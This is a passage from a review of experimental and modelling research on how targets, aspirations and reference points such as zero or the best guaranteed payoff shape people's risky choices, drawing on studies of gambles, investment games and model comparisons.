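Other researchers have assigned targets to people making investment choices. Sokołowska (2006), in *Risk Perception and Acceptance*, gave 305 students a target return and pairs of risky projects, and asked which project in each pair was riskier and which they would choose. Changing the target changed their choices but not their ranking of the projects by risk.

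Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012), in *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór* (Aspirations, risk judgement and choice), repeated the test with 72 employees of a high-tech company. The employees imagined investing a prize of 100,000 złoty in shares, and saw charts of past prices. Half of them needed a return of 10% to pay for an attractive holiday abroad, and the other half needed 20%. When choosing between a steady share and a volatile one, 58% of those with the lower target chose the steady share, compared with 33% of those with the higher target. On a scale from 0 to 7, the two groups rated the risk of the steady share at 1.44 and 1.72, and that of the volatile share at 5.03 and 4.97. Neither difference suggests that the target affected how risky the shares seemed.

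These ratings conflict with the way many executives define risk. In a survey cited by Payne and colleagues, chief financial officers at Fortune 500 firms most often defined an investment's risk as the probability of missing a target return. By that definition, the steady share should have seemed much riskier to the employees who needed 20%. Those employees seem instead to have judged risk by how much the price moved, and to have considered the target separately when they chose.

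Sokołowska and colleagues also tested 93 tournament bridge players. The players imagined being halfway through a knock-out match, either 35 points ahead or 35 points behind. For each of six deals, they chose between a safe contract and one that was harder to make but scored more. Players who were ahead chose the safe contract more often on every deal, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. On those deals, 95% of players who were ahead chose it against 69% of those who were behind, 79% against 56%, and 54% against 31%.

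The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of making each contract, but this is weaker evidence than the employees' ratings. Each player estimated the chances only for the contract they had chosen, so people who thought a contract was too risky gave no estimate for it. The rules of the match can also explain the choices. The losing team is eliminated however small the margin, so a team that is well behind has good reason to gamble even if its players never think in terms of targets outside the match.

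### Games that pay only above a minimum

Several laboratory games include a need threshold like the tenant's rent, in that a player who finishes below a minimum total gets nothing. The idea comes from biology. In 1981, David Stephens modelled an animal that must collect enough food by the end of a period or starve. Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, represents this as a utility function with a single step, where the step is starvation. If the total amount of food is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of falling short of a requirement R is:

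$$P(\text{total} < R) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

A smaller σ lowers this chance when the mean is above the requirement, and a larger σ lowers it when the mean is below. *When and why do people avoid unknown probabilities in decisions under uncertainty?* (Rode, Cosmides and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of someone who needs 500 calories a day and can look for food in places that yield 600 on average. This person falls short on 2% of days if the standard deviation is 50, and on 31% if it is 200. Someone who needs 700 calories should choose the more variable place, because they would fall short there on 69% of days, compared with 98% in the steadier one.

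The best policy also depends on how many choices are left. Suppose a game has two rounds. In each round the player takes either a sure 2 points or a coin flip for 4 points or nothing, and the game pays only players who finish with at least 6. We can work backwards from the last round:

| Points after round 1 | Chance of payment with the sure 2 | Chance of payment with the coin flip | Best choice in round 2 |
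|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 50% | sure 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | coin flip |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | either |

Taking the sure 2 in the first round gives the player a 50% chance of payment if they flip the coin next. Flipping first also gives a 50% chance, because half the time the player gets 4 points and can secure payment by taking the sure 2 next, and otherwise they get 0 points and can't be paid. A player who always takes the sure 2 never gets paid, and one who always flips gets paid only 25% of the time.

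If the minimum were 4 points, a player at the start would be 4 short and should take the sure 2 twice. A player who is 4 short with only one round left has to flip the coin. Stephens's model likewise predicts that an animal that has not yet met its needs will take more risk as its chances to feed run out.

Rode and colleagues tested the basic rule on 31 students. Each student needed to draw a certain number of black balls in ten draws, putting the ball back each time, and could draw from either of two boxes of 100 balls. The students knew how many balls were black in one box. In the other, every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely. If the researchers picked a student to play for real, drawing the required number gave the student a 50% chance of winning $20.

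With the unknown box, every total from 0 to 10 black balls is about equally likely, so the chance of drawing at least k is about (11 − k)/11. When the known box had 50 black balls and students needed to draw at least four, the chance of success was 83% with the known box and 64% with the unknown box, and 94% of students chose the known box. When they needed at least seven, the chances were 17% and 36%, and 67% chose the unknown box. Across 20 such problems, the difference in the chance of success between the boxes accounted for 91% of the variation in choices. Students also had a slight extra preference for the known box.

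Du Buisson de Courson reviews games in which players know the risks of both options. Pietras and Hackenberg (2001) had three adults press buttons to collect a minimum number of points. They preferred a button with a fixed yield when it would meet the minimum, and switched to one with a variable yield when it wouldn't. Mishra and Lalumière (2010) had 115 students pick apples from virtual trees that gave the same number on average but varied by different amounts. To earn $2, a student had to pick enough apples to "survive the week". The more likely the steadier tree was to leave students short, the more often they chose the more variable one.

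In a game by Radkani and colleagues (2023), players could work alone, cooperate, or steal points from each other. Stealing could earn many points but could also lead to a fine. Players stole more when they had fewer points than they needed for a cash bonus. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the starting points, so the difference can't be due to dishonest players having ended up with less.

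Players could produce all of these results without having targets of their own. In the game with the boxes, black balls beyond the requirement earn nothing, so anyone who prefers $20 to nothing should choose the box with the better chance of winning the $20, whatever the shape of their utility curve. In the points games, points matter only because they lead to payment. The researchers built the jump into the payment rule, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible will behave as if pursuing a target.

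The games show that people can recognise a threshold, judge their chances of reaching it and adjust their choices to match. Du Buisson de Courson notes that fixed differences in personality can't explain the results, because in most of the experiments the same person switched between safe and risky options.

People don't always follow the best policy, even when they would earn more by doing so. In *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) gave participants 5,600 points and put some of them at stake in each of 104 rounds. Participants could accept a sure loss or take a gamble that would lose either all the points at stake or none. Some blocks of rounds had a minimum of 2,800 or 3,600 points, and participants who finished below it earned nothing. The 43 participants in the analysis gambled 58.1% of the time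 with no minimum, 59.9% with the lower minimum and 62.6% with the higher one.

Under Stephens's rule, participants should play safe with the lower minimum, because always accepting the sure loss would leave them above 2,800. They gambled slightly more instead. The higher minimum is a poor test, since participants missed it in 98.8% of blocks and gambling could rarely have helped them reach it. Wyszynski and Diederich also looked for a change in risk-taking once a participant was halfway to the threshold, and found one in only about a sixth of participants. However, participants had only one or three seconds for each choice, and the display didn't show how many rounds were left.

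The wording of the options had a larger effect than the minimum did. Participants gambled 65.5% of the time when the sure option stated what they would lose, and 55.0% when it stated what they would keep. According to Du Buisson de Courson, Mishra and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in two experiments with students, where both wording and need affected choices but need had a considerably larger effect.

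### Targets that people set for themselves

Hoffmann, Henry and Kalogeras (2012), in *Aspirations as reference points*, asked people to set their own targets and offered no reward for reaching them. Dutch students imagined taking €100 to a casino for three hours and stated how much they would like to have at the end. They then made six choices among three slot machines and a sure €3 for not playing. The riskiest machine had a 45% chance each of winning or losing €40, so it broke even on average. The safest had a 60% chance of winning €15 and a 30% chance of losing €15, for an average gain of €4.50. Five students, drawn at random, received their winnings in cash, so students who took more risk to reach an aspiration gave up money on average.

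The researchers excluded 32 of the 217 students who had misjudged which machines were riskier and 13 whose aspiration was not above €100. The table gives the average riskiness of the remaining 172 students' choices, with higher numbers for riskier options.

| Decision | Students with less than €100 | Students between €100 and their aspiration | Students who had reached their aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
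| 2nd | 3.01 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 4th | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| 6th | 3.32 | 2.93 | 1.86 |

In the early decisions, students who had not reached their aspiration took about the same risk whether they were above or below their starting wealth of €100. By the sixth decision, those below €100 were taking significantly more risk than those between €100 and their aspiration. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the aspiration is the main reference point early on, and that starting wealth becomes important later. But the aspiration still mattered in the last decision, when the difference in risk between students above and below it was 1.07, compared with 0.39 for students above and below €100.

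Among students who had between €100 and their aspiration, those who could no longer reach the aspiration took more risk in the fourth and fifth decisions than those who still could. In the fourth, their average scores were 3.29 and 2.75, respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected students who could no longer reach their aspiration to fall back on protecting their €100. They suggest disappointment, anger or a lack of care as possible reasons for the greater risk-taking.

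Another possibility is that people who like risk also state high aspirations. They would then be more likely to find their aspiration out of reach, but would keep choosing risky machines because they like risk. This could also explain some of the pattern in the table, because students who wanted only a little more than €100 reached their aspiration more easily and may have been more cautious from the start.

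Because the machines' outcomes were random, winners and losers can be compared more fairly. Students who won on their first choice had taken the same average risk as students who lost, 3.04. On the next choice, the winners' average fell to 2.77, while the losers' barely changed, at 3.01. This is what we would expect if the students had targets, since the winners had moved closer to theirs.

After two rounds the pattern reversed. Students who had lost twice lowered their score from 3.31 to 2.69, although they were now further from their aspiration. Those who had won twice raised theirs from 2.81 to 3.10, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. The winners might have raised their aspirations between rounds, but this can't be checked because the students stated an aspiration only once, before the first choice.

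## Experiments on the chance of winning or losing

The students in the casino experiment named their own aspirations, but in most gambles for money, zero is an obvious one because it separates winning from losing. If people treat zero as a target, their utility should have a jump there, not just a kink. Payne and colleagues shifted every payoff by a large amount, which could not distinguish a jump from a kink. Later researchers changed single payoffs, in some cases by as little as €1.50.

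### Adding money to one outcome

John Payne introduced one such test in 2005, in which a person can add money to one of the outcomes of a gamble. For example, the gamble might be equally likely to pay 60, 45, −20, −40 or −80, and the person can add 30 to either the −20 or the −80. Both additions raise the average payoff by 6. Adding to the −20 turns it into a gain of 10, which raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Adding to the −80 reduces the worst loss to 50 but leaves the chance of winning at 40%.

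Anyone with a concave utility function should cut the worst loss. Doing so leaves outcomes of −20 and −50, whereas adding a chance of winning leaves 10 and −80, which have the same total but are further apart. Cumulative prospect theory, with its 1992 parameter values, predicts the same choice. Under the theory, the gamble is worth −17.2 with the smaller worst loss and −21.7 with the extra chance of winning.

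Venkatraman, Payne and colleagues (2009), in *Separate Neural Mechanisms Underlie Choices and Strategic Preferences in Risky Decision Making*, gave similar choices to 128 young adults in one experiment and 71 in another. Participants could either raise their chance of winning or improve the worst loss or the best gain. When both options added the same amount to the average payoff, participants chose the higher chance of winning 69% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second. They still chose it 59% and 58% of the time when it meant giving up some average payoff.

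The second experiment also included gambles in which neither addition could change the chance of winning. For example, the middle outcome might start at 5 instead of 0, or rise only from −20 to −5. Participants added money to the middle outcome in 39% of these choices. If utility were a smooth curve, such small changes in the payoffs would hardly affect choices, so the drop from 65% to 39% is good evidence that crossing zero matters.

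In another set of gambles, participants could remove the only possible loss or create the only possible gain, and they did so 83% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because in one of these gambles they could raise either −10 to 20 or 50 to 80, and any concave utility function favours raising the −10.

The participants in these two experiments received a fixed payment whatever they chose. Another 23 people made similar choices in a brain scanner and could win or lose money on two of their gambles. When the additions were worth about the same, they chose a higher chance of winning over a larger best gain 70% of the time and over a smaller worst loss 68% of the time. A concave utility function predicts only the first of these preferences. The table shows how their choices depended on what they had to give up.

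| Addition that raised the chance of winning, compared with the alternative | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| More money, on a more likely outcome | 91% |
| Same money, equally likely outcome | 69% |
| Less money, equally likely outcome | 46% |
| Same money, on a less likely outcome | 34% |
| Less money, on a less likely outcome | 29% |

If these people had a target at zero, most of them were willing to miss it for enough money. Their choices also varied widely, from two of the 23 who always chose the higher chance of winning to one who never did. People who scored high on a questionnaire about always seeking the best option chose the higher chance of winning less often, with a correlation of −0.67 in the scanner group and −0.26 in the group of 71.

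Shalvi (2012), in *Dishonestly increasing the likelihood of winning*, found that people prefer to turn a loss into a gain even when they have to perform well to do it. The preference was stronger when they were likely to succeed.

### Eye movements and brain activity

People might choose the higher chance of winning because they value winning in itself, or because counting the winning outcomes is easier than weighing all the amounts. Venkatraman and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because participants made these choices faster. Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014), in *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, combined choice data with eye tracking across three studies. Where people looked before deciding predicted their choices on individual problems. Use of the heuristic, or mental shortcut, varied between people and contexts, so the researchers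 concluded that people have several strategies for risky choices.

In *The Rational Adolescent*, Kwak, Payne and colleagues describe the eye movements in more detail. They analysed data from 33 young adults and 20 adolescents choosing among three gambles, each with three equally likely outcomes. In half of the main trials, all three gambles had the same average payoff, but one had the largest gain, one had the smallest worst loss, and one had two winning outcomes instead of one. Both age groups chose the gamble with two winning outcomes most often.

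People who chose this gamble more often spent more of their time looking at the middle outcomes and looked at fewer numbers overall. Adults' attention shifted towards this gamble as each trial went on, and they looked at more of the outcomes when the gambles were random and offered no obvious way to raise the chance of winning. Adolescents spread their attention more evenly, took longer, and chose the gamble with the smallest worst loss more often than adults did.

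We would expect this from people who look for the gamble with the most winning outcomes and then stop. But the link between looking less and choosing that gamble comes from adolescents and adults combined, so part of it may only reflect the difference between the two groups. People who value winning would also look at the middle outcomes, because those determine which gamble is more likely to win. The eye movements therefore show that people pay attention to the chance of winning, but they don't show why people do so.

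The brain scans have a similar limitation. When participants chose the higher chance of winning, Venkatraman and colleagues saw more activity in parietal and lateral prefrontal regions, which researchers often link to deliberate control and judging probabilities. Choices that reduced the worst loss were associated with activity in the anterior insula, and those that raised the best gain with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, also showed a larger difference between its responses to gains and losses in people who favoured the chance of winning.

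That last finding is consistent with a strong sensitivity to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, but the researchers could not tell whether this sensitivity causes the preference. Brain activity also did little to improve predictions of single choices. Adding it to a statistical model that used a person's overall tendency raised the model's fit from 0.069 to 0.081, where 1 is a perfect fit.

### Moving small payoffs across zero

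*Do people care about loss probabilities?* (Zeisberger, 2022) used simpler lotteries with four equally likely outcomes. In Experiment 1, 141 students started with €50 and chose between two lotteries in each of three tasks. One student in 20 received real money based on one of their choices.

| Task | Lottery A (€) | Lottery B (€) | Chance of a loss, A and B | Average payoff, A and B (€) | Share choosing A |
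|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | 25%, 75% | 2.13, 3.63 | 68.8% |
| 2 | −45, −1, −0.50, 52 | −40, −6, −2, 56 | 75%, 75% | 1.38, 2.00 | 41.8% |
| 3 | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.50, 1, 56 | 25%, 25% | 3.75, 4.38 | 51.1% |

In Task 1, lottery B had the higher average payoff, the smaller worst loss and the larger best gain. Cumulative prospect theory also ranks it higher, at −7.50 against −9.20 for lottery A. Yet most students chose A, which was much less likely to lose money. Their preference for A disappeared in Tasks 2 and 3, where both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. B's advantage in average payoff was only about €0.63 in those tasks, compared with €1.50 in Task 1, so students who cared only about the average should have found A more tempting than in Task 1.

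A modest jump at zero could explain the result. In Task 1, lottery A is 50 percentage points more likely to produce a gain, which gives it an advantage of half the jump. Someone who otherwise values money at face value will choose A if the jump is worth more than €3. In Tasks 2 and 3, both lotteries benefit equally from the jump, so this person chooses B.

The main alternative is that utility bends much more sharply than usual. With a curvature parameter of 0.60 instead of the standard 0.88, cumulative prospect theory also favours A in Task 1. But it also favours A in Task 2, where most students chose B.

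### Repeated choices and learning from experience

Zeisberger ran five more experiments to test whether the effect lasted when people chose repeatedly or had to discover the outcomes for themselves. Experiments 2 to 5 had 47, 54, 63 and 74 participants. Lottery A again had a 25% chance of a loss, and lottery B had a 75% chance but a higher average payoff. The amounts were smaller this time. In Experiment 2, A paid −€1.30, €0.05, €0.10 or €1.30, and B paid −€0.80, −€0.10, −€0.05 or €1.60.

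| Experiment | Decision in each round | Outcomes known in advance? | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Choose A or B | Yes | 74.3% chose A | 72.9% chose A |
| 3 | Choose A or B | No | 53.0% chose A | 61.8% chose A |
| 4 | Divide money between A and B | No | 49.6% in A (first round only) | 55.4% in A |
| 5 | Decide how much to invest in the one lottery on offer | Yes | – | 67.8% invested in A, 38.5% in B |
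| 6 | Decide how much to invest in the one lottery on offer | No | 26.1% invested in A, 26.0% in B | 44.3% invested in A, 26.8% in B |

The evidence is strongest when people knew the outcomes in advance. In Experiments 3 and 4, the shift towards A over the last ten rounds was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level, though in Experiment 4 it was significant over the last five rounds. The difference was clear in Experiment 6, even though participants had to learn the outcomes from experience.

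If these participants had a target, it must have applied to each round separately rather than to finishing the whole session ahead. Someone who chose A in all 50 rounds of Experiment 2 would have roughly a 39% chance of finishing with a loss, compared with 10% for someone who always chose B. Zeisberger also reports a survey by Shefrin (2015), in which 80% of 25 MBA students preferred A for a single round, but only 56% did when choosing for 25 rounds at once.

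Participants may have invested more in A partly because they wrongly believed it paid better. A week after Experiment 5, Zeisberger asked them how much they would expect to have if they started with 20 Swiss francs and invested everything in all 25 rounds. The median answers were 24.5 francs for A and 23.0 for B, while the correct answers were 22.0 and 29.9. However, in a repeat of the experiment, 64 people were told each lottery's average return and still invested 61.2% in A and 40.9% in B.

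### Gains and losses or total wealth

To explain these results, Zeisberger proposes replacing the kink at zero with a jump, using the weights on overall success and failure that Diecidue and Van De Ven added to expected utility. Zeisberger argues that giving more weight to the probabilities of losses would not explain the results, because under cumulative prospect theory this mainly increases the weight on the largest loss, which makes B more attractive. The only serious alternative is very sharp curvature around zero, which resembles a jump more closely as it gets sharper.

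A smooth utility function for total wealth can't produce this behaviour. Gaining or losing 50 cents barely changes anyone's wealth, so it should barely change their choices. Adding a jump at a fixed level of wealth doesn't help, because a student with €2,000 would need the jump at €2,000, then at €2,050 after winning €50. In Experiment 2, participants' wealth changed after every round, yet they chose A about as often at the end as at the start. A utility function for gains and losses can describe this with a single jump at zero, because zero always means the person's current wealth.

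### A test that found no jump

Diecidue and colleagues found no jump at zero. According to Zeisberger, they measured certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person considers as good as the lottery.

An invented pair of lotteries shows why a jump should be visible in these amounts. The first pays 50 or −1 with equal probability, and the second pays 50 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who values money at face value has certainty equivalents of 24.50 and 25.50. If losses count double, which puts a kink in utility at zero, they are 24.00 and 25.50. If instead any gain brings an extra 20 units of utility, the first lottery has an expected utility of 34.50. A sure gain also earns the extra 20, so the lottery's certainty equivalent is 14.50. The second lottery's is still 25.50. Changing one payoff from −1 to 1 therefore raises the certainty equivalent by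 11.00 with the jump, compared with 1.50 with the kink.

Diecidue and colleagues based their two experiments on this kind of discontinuity. They also varied the lotteries' complexity by changing the number of outcomes and using either round or awkward probabilities. They found no support for an aspiration at zero in either the simple or complex lotteries. Overall, their results were consistent with prospect theory, but also with a population in which people have different aspirations.

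### Why the findings might differ

Complexity could explain only part of the disagreement. People have more reason to count winning outcomes when a gamble has many numbers, and Fan, Elsey and colleagues (2025), in *Overt Visual Attention in the Formation of Preference Between Complex Lottery Options*, found that different models best predicted choices between simple lotteries and choices between complex ones. Their results suggest that people compare complex lotteries one attribute at a time. But Diecidue and colleagues found no jump in complex lotteries either, and Zeisberger found the effect in fairly simple ones.

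The type of decision may matter more. Choosing between two lotteries makes it easy to compare their chances of winning, while naming a sure amount may focus attention on the money. But direct comparison isn't essential, because participants in Zeisberger's investment experiments saw only one lottery.

Low stakes are a less likely explanation. Most of these experiments paid little, and some didn't pay people based on their choices. But Zeisberger cites Levy and Levy (2009), who found a similar pattern with real stakes of up to $1,500, and among fund managers and financial analysts.

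A small jump in a minority of people could produce both results. The share choosing A fell by 27 percentage points between Zeisberger's first two tasks, so at least 27% of the students must have switched from A to B. Suppose 27% of people have a jump of 4 at zero, enough to make them choose A in Task 1, and everyone else values money at face value. For the two invented lotteries, the average certainty equivalent would then rise by about 1.54 when the −1 becomes 1. A kink that makes losses count double would raise it by 1.50, so an experimenter looking at averages could easily mistake the jump for a kink.

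This explanation still requires many people to have a target at or very near zero. If targets were spread widely over other amounts, few students would have cared whether a payoff was €0.50 or −€0.50. A person's feelings about zero may also matter. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, found that people who feel good about their reference point are often loss averse, while those who feel bad about it often give more weight to gains.

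### When loss aversion may be a preference for winning

Behaviour that looks like loss aversion can also come from attention to the chance of winning. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, asked Israeli students to choose between a sure 5 shekels and an equal chance of winning 15 or losing 5. Both options are worth 5 on average. Someone who gives losses extra weight should take the sure 5, and so should someone who wants the best chance of a gain. We therefore can't infer from the sure choice which motive a person has.

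When the amounts were in shekels, 51% of students chose the gamble. Another group saw the same amounts in agoras, each worth a hundredth of a shekel, so they chose between a sure 500 and a gamble for 1,500 or −500. Only 38% gambled. Because the money was the same, no utility function for money can explain this difference, with or without a jump or kink. Ert and Erev suggest that large numbers encourage people to simplify the problem by looking at the chances of gaining and losing, though the large numbers may also confuse people.

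A choice in which both options have the same chance of a loss is a better test of loss aversion. Ert and Erev asked 72 students to choose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20. Loss aversion predicts a preference for the smaller bet, while a jump at zero predicts no preference. The larger bet was chosen by 58% of the students.

The researchers then added 20 shekels to every payoff, so the smaller bet paid 30 or 10 and the larger one paid 40 or nothing. Only 31% chose the larger bet, perhaps because only that bet could leave them with nothing. But ordinary caution about gains could also explain this. In the earlier experiment, only 31% chose an equal chance of 50 or 30 shekels over a sure 40, although every outcome was well above zero.

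## Statistical comparisons of models of risky choice

Most of the experiments so far tested for a single effect, such as a jump at zero. A model comparison tests which formula best predicts many choices between different gambles.

### What a model comparison can decide

Most formulas have free parameters, which are numbers that the researcher adjusts to fit the data. A formula with enough of them can reproduce 70 choices exactly, including any the person made by mistake, and still predict the next choice badly. Researchers therefore penalise a formula for each extra parameter, or they fit it to some of the choices and check how well it predicts the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this second method until every choice has been held out of the fitting.

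A statistical comparison identifies the formula that best predicts choices among the kinds of gambles in the dataset, but people may not think in terms of that formula. A comparison also can't distinguish between formulas that predict the same choices, such as a utility curve and the equivalent uncertain target. But it can test narrower claims, such as whether utility jumps at a particular amount or whether the target depends on the options.

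The choice of comparison model also matters, because a model can outperform cumulative prospect theory and still be wrong. Many studies use that theory as the benchmark, but Kellen (2020) points to a growing number of choice paradoxes that contradict it.

### Security, potential and aspiration

The psychologist Lola Lopes made the aspiration level a separate part of a theory of risky choice. Lopes, in *Between Hope and Fear*, proposes two factors. One is whether a person pays more attention to the bad outcomes (security) or the good ones (potential). The other is the aspiration level. The later mathematical version is called SP/A theory. For a gamble X with payoffs v₁ < v₂ < … and v₀ = 0, we can write its two parts as:

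$$SP = \sum_i h\big(P(X \ge v_i)\big)\,(v_i - v_{i-1}), \qquad A = P(X \ge \alpha)$$

The first part, SP, divides the payoffs into steps and weights each step by h(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that far. If h leaves probabilities unchanged, SP is the average payoff. A security-minded person might have h(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance into a weight of 0.25, so a coin flip for 100 scores 25. A potential-minded person might have h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², which gives a weight of 0.75 and a score of 75. A sure 50 scores 50 for both.

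The second part is the chance of reaching the aspiration level α. If α is 40, the security-minded person has two reasons to take the sure 50. If α is 60, only the coin flip can reach it, so the two parts conflict and the choice depends on the weight given to each. A cautious person may therefore gamble without having become less cautious.

Like SP/A theory, cumulative prospect theory weights gains by the chance of getting at least that much. *SP/A and CPT* (Rieger, 2010) shows that the two theories are mathematically very similar in a suitable framework, although they start from different psychological principles.

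Lopes and Oden (1999), in *The role of aspiration level in risky choice*, tested SP/A theory and cumulative prospect theory on the same data. In their first experiment, SP/A with six parameters fit the choices better. This supports including an aspiration level, but the theories also weight probabilities differently, which may explain part of the better fit.

### The best guaranteed payoff as a target

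In SP/A, the researcher has to estimate α or assume a value for it. *Target-Adjusted Utility Functions and Expected-Utility Paradoxes* (Schneider and Day, 2018) instead takes the target from the options. The target is the maximin payoff, the highest of the options' worst payoffs, which is the most a person can be sure of getting. In this model, people maximise expected utility relative to the target, without distorting probabilities.

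Another pair of Kahneman and Tversky's problems shows how this can produce an Allais paradox. Given a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of people chose the sure 3,000. Given a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The second problem divides both chances in the first by four, which can't reverse a preference under expected utility.

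Suppose people value a payoff at its face value, minus k for every unit it falls short of the target. This formula is simpler than Schneider and Day's model, but it is enough to show the mechanism.

| Options | Target | Value of the chance of 3,000 | Value of the chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure, or 4,000 with an 80% chance | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 − 600k |
| 3,000 with a 25% chance, or 4,000 with a 20% chance | 0 | 750 | 800 |

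In the first problem, the gamble has a 20% chance of falling 3,000 short, which lowers its value by 600 × k. Anyone with a k above one-third takes the sure 3,000. In the second problem, both options can pay nothing, so the target is zero and neither option can fall short. The same person then prefers the chance of 4,000.

LiCalzi explained the other Allais problem in a similar way, by assuming that a sure payoff attracts the target, but chose the strength of that attraction to fit the answers. Schneider and Day's rule sets the target without using the answers, which makes the rule easier to prove wrong.

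They report that their model also explains why the paradox depends on the size of the payoffs, which standard versions of cumulative prospect theory can't. The simple formula above can't explain this either, because dividing every payoff by 100 changes none of its predictions. But if the penalty is 0.001 times the square of the shortfall, the gamble for 4,000 is worth 1,400, less than the sure 3,000. With payoffs of 40 and 30, the gamble is worth 31.82, more than the sure 30, so the paradox disappears.

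Blavatskyy reviewed 83 experiments from 30 studies and found that the paradox is fragile. It is most likely to appear with large hypothetical payoffs, which fits this account. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the lowest and highest outcomes. A penalty for missing the guaranteed payoff can't by itself produce that reversal, because it makes the gamble less attractive only when a sure payoff is available.

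Schneider and Day conclude that their model explains behaviour well in three prominent laboratory experiments. A test against other possible reference points came two years later.

### Which reference points people use

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) compared the maximin payoff with five other reference point rules. They asked 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices between two lotteries. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and those who did won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary.

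The researchers used one general formula for all six rules, with an S-shaped utility curve, a kink at the reference point and distorted probabilities. They then estimated the probability that each person used each rule. The table applies the rules to one of the 70 choices. The first lottery in that choice offered a 75% chance of 209 and a 25% chance of 407, and the second offered a 50% chance of 143 and a 50% chance of 407.

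| Rule for the reference point | Reference point in this choice | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| Best guaranteed payoff (maximin) | 209 | 30% |
| The lower of the two lotteries' highest payoffs | 407 | 10% |
| The payoff with the highest probability | 209 | 1% |
| Each lottery's own average | 258.50 for the first, 275 for the second | 6% |
| Each lottery's own range of outcomes | Varies at random | 20% |

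The shares are medians of separate estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. Someone who measures outcomes against the status quo sees no possible loss in either lottery, while someone who measures them against the guaranteed 209 sees no possible loss in the first lottery but an even chance of losing 66 in the second.

For 107 of the 139 people, one rule had at least a 50% probability of being the one they used, and about 70% of these people used the status quo or the maximin payoff. The two rules together accounted for 60 to 75% of people in the other versions of the formula that Baillon and colleagues tried. In one version, the maximin payoff alone accounted for 44% of people.

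This is good support for Schneider and Day's choice of target, but not for their claim that probabilities need no distortion. Among people whom the researchers classed as using the maximin payoff, the median distortion was severe. The fitted curve gives a 5% chance a weight of about 27%, and a 95% chance a weight of about 61%.

We also can't learn from the study how many people have targets of their own. Baillon and colleagues left out goals and aspirations because they wanted rules that need only the payoffs and probabilities, and a researcher would have to ask people about their goals. Their formula has a kink at the reference point but no jump, so the 30% who used the maximin payoff cared about falling below it but weren't necessarily trying to maximise their chance of reaching it.

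In cross-validation, the fitted model predicted about 70% of the held-out choices. People who faced the same problem twice gave the same answer 68.7% of the time. Because these figures are similar, Baillon and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors were probably noise. But a better model may be possible. If people picked their preferred lottery 81% of the time on every problem, they would repeat their answer about 69% of the time, and a perfect model would predict 81% of their choices. An aspiration level could account for some of the gap between 70% and 81%.

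Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, tested a reference point closer to an assigned target, an amount that the experimenter said participants were expected to earn. They compared it with the status quo and with the average earnings that people expected of their peers. The status quo was again the most common reference point, but the experimenter's figure was the second most common. This fits the earlier experiments in which managers changed their choices when researchers gave them a different target.

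Some people may have no separate reference point. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted five kinds of model to the choices of undergraduates and MBA students who could win or lose real money. They found that most of the students combined the payoffs with the money they already had in the experiment. Someone who does this treats starting with 50 and losing 10 as ending up with 40, so there is no reason to expect a jump or kink where gains turn into losses.

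### Large datasets and flexible models

A comparison based on 70 choices can only test formulas that someone has already proposed. With thousands of problems, researchers can also have a computer search for a formula and see whether simple ideas about targets still help.

In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) held a competition in which researchers submitted models to predict choices in new problems. Their own model, BEAST, starts with each option's average payoff and adds the results of a few imagined draws. It has no curve for distorting probabilities. Variants of it predicted the new choices well.

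Two parts of BEAST resemble targets. Some of the imagined draws keep only the sign of a payoff, so a gain of 1 counts as much as a gain of 100. This is equivalent to a target at zero. The model also assumes that people try to avoid regret by choosing the option more likely to give the better outcome. This is again the rule of maximizing P(X ≥ T), with the other option's payoff as the target T.

These two ingredients can lead to different predictions. In each of Zeisberger's first three tasks, lottery A pays more than lottery B in 9 of the 16 equally likely combinations of outcomes, assuming the lotteries are independent. If people cared only about which lottery was more likely to pay more, A should have been about equally popular in all three tasks. Instead, A was clearly more popular only in the first task, where it was more likely to avoid a loss. The sign of the payoffs can explain this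 difference.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on about 13,000 problems (the choices13k dataset). They fitted neural networks, which can learn almost any function, under different restrictions. One network had to calculate an expected utility but could learn any utility curve. Another could also distort probabilities in any way. Less restricted networks, which could value a payoff differently depending on what else was on offer, predicted choices better.

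This result counts against any theory with a single fixed target for money, because such a target is one kind of utility curve, and the best curve the first network could find was not enough. The result is compatible with a target that changes with the options, such as the maximin payoff. But a payoff's value can depend on the other options in many ways, so the success of a network that allows such dependence isn't specific evidence for targets.

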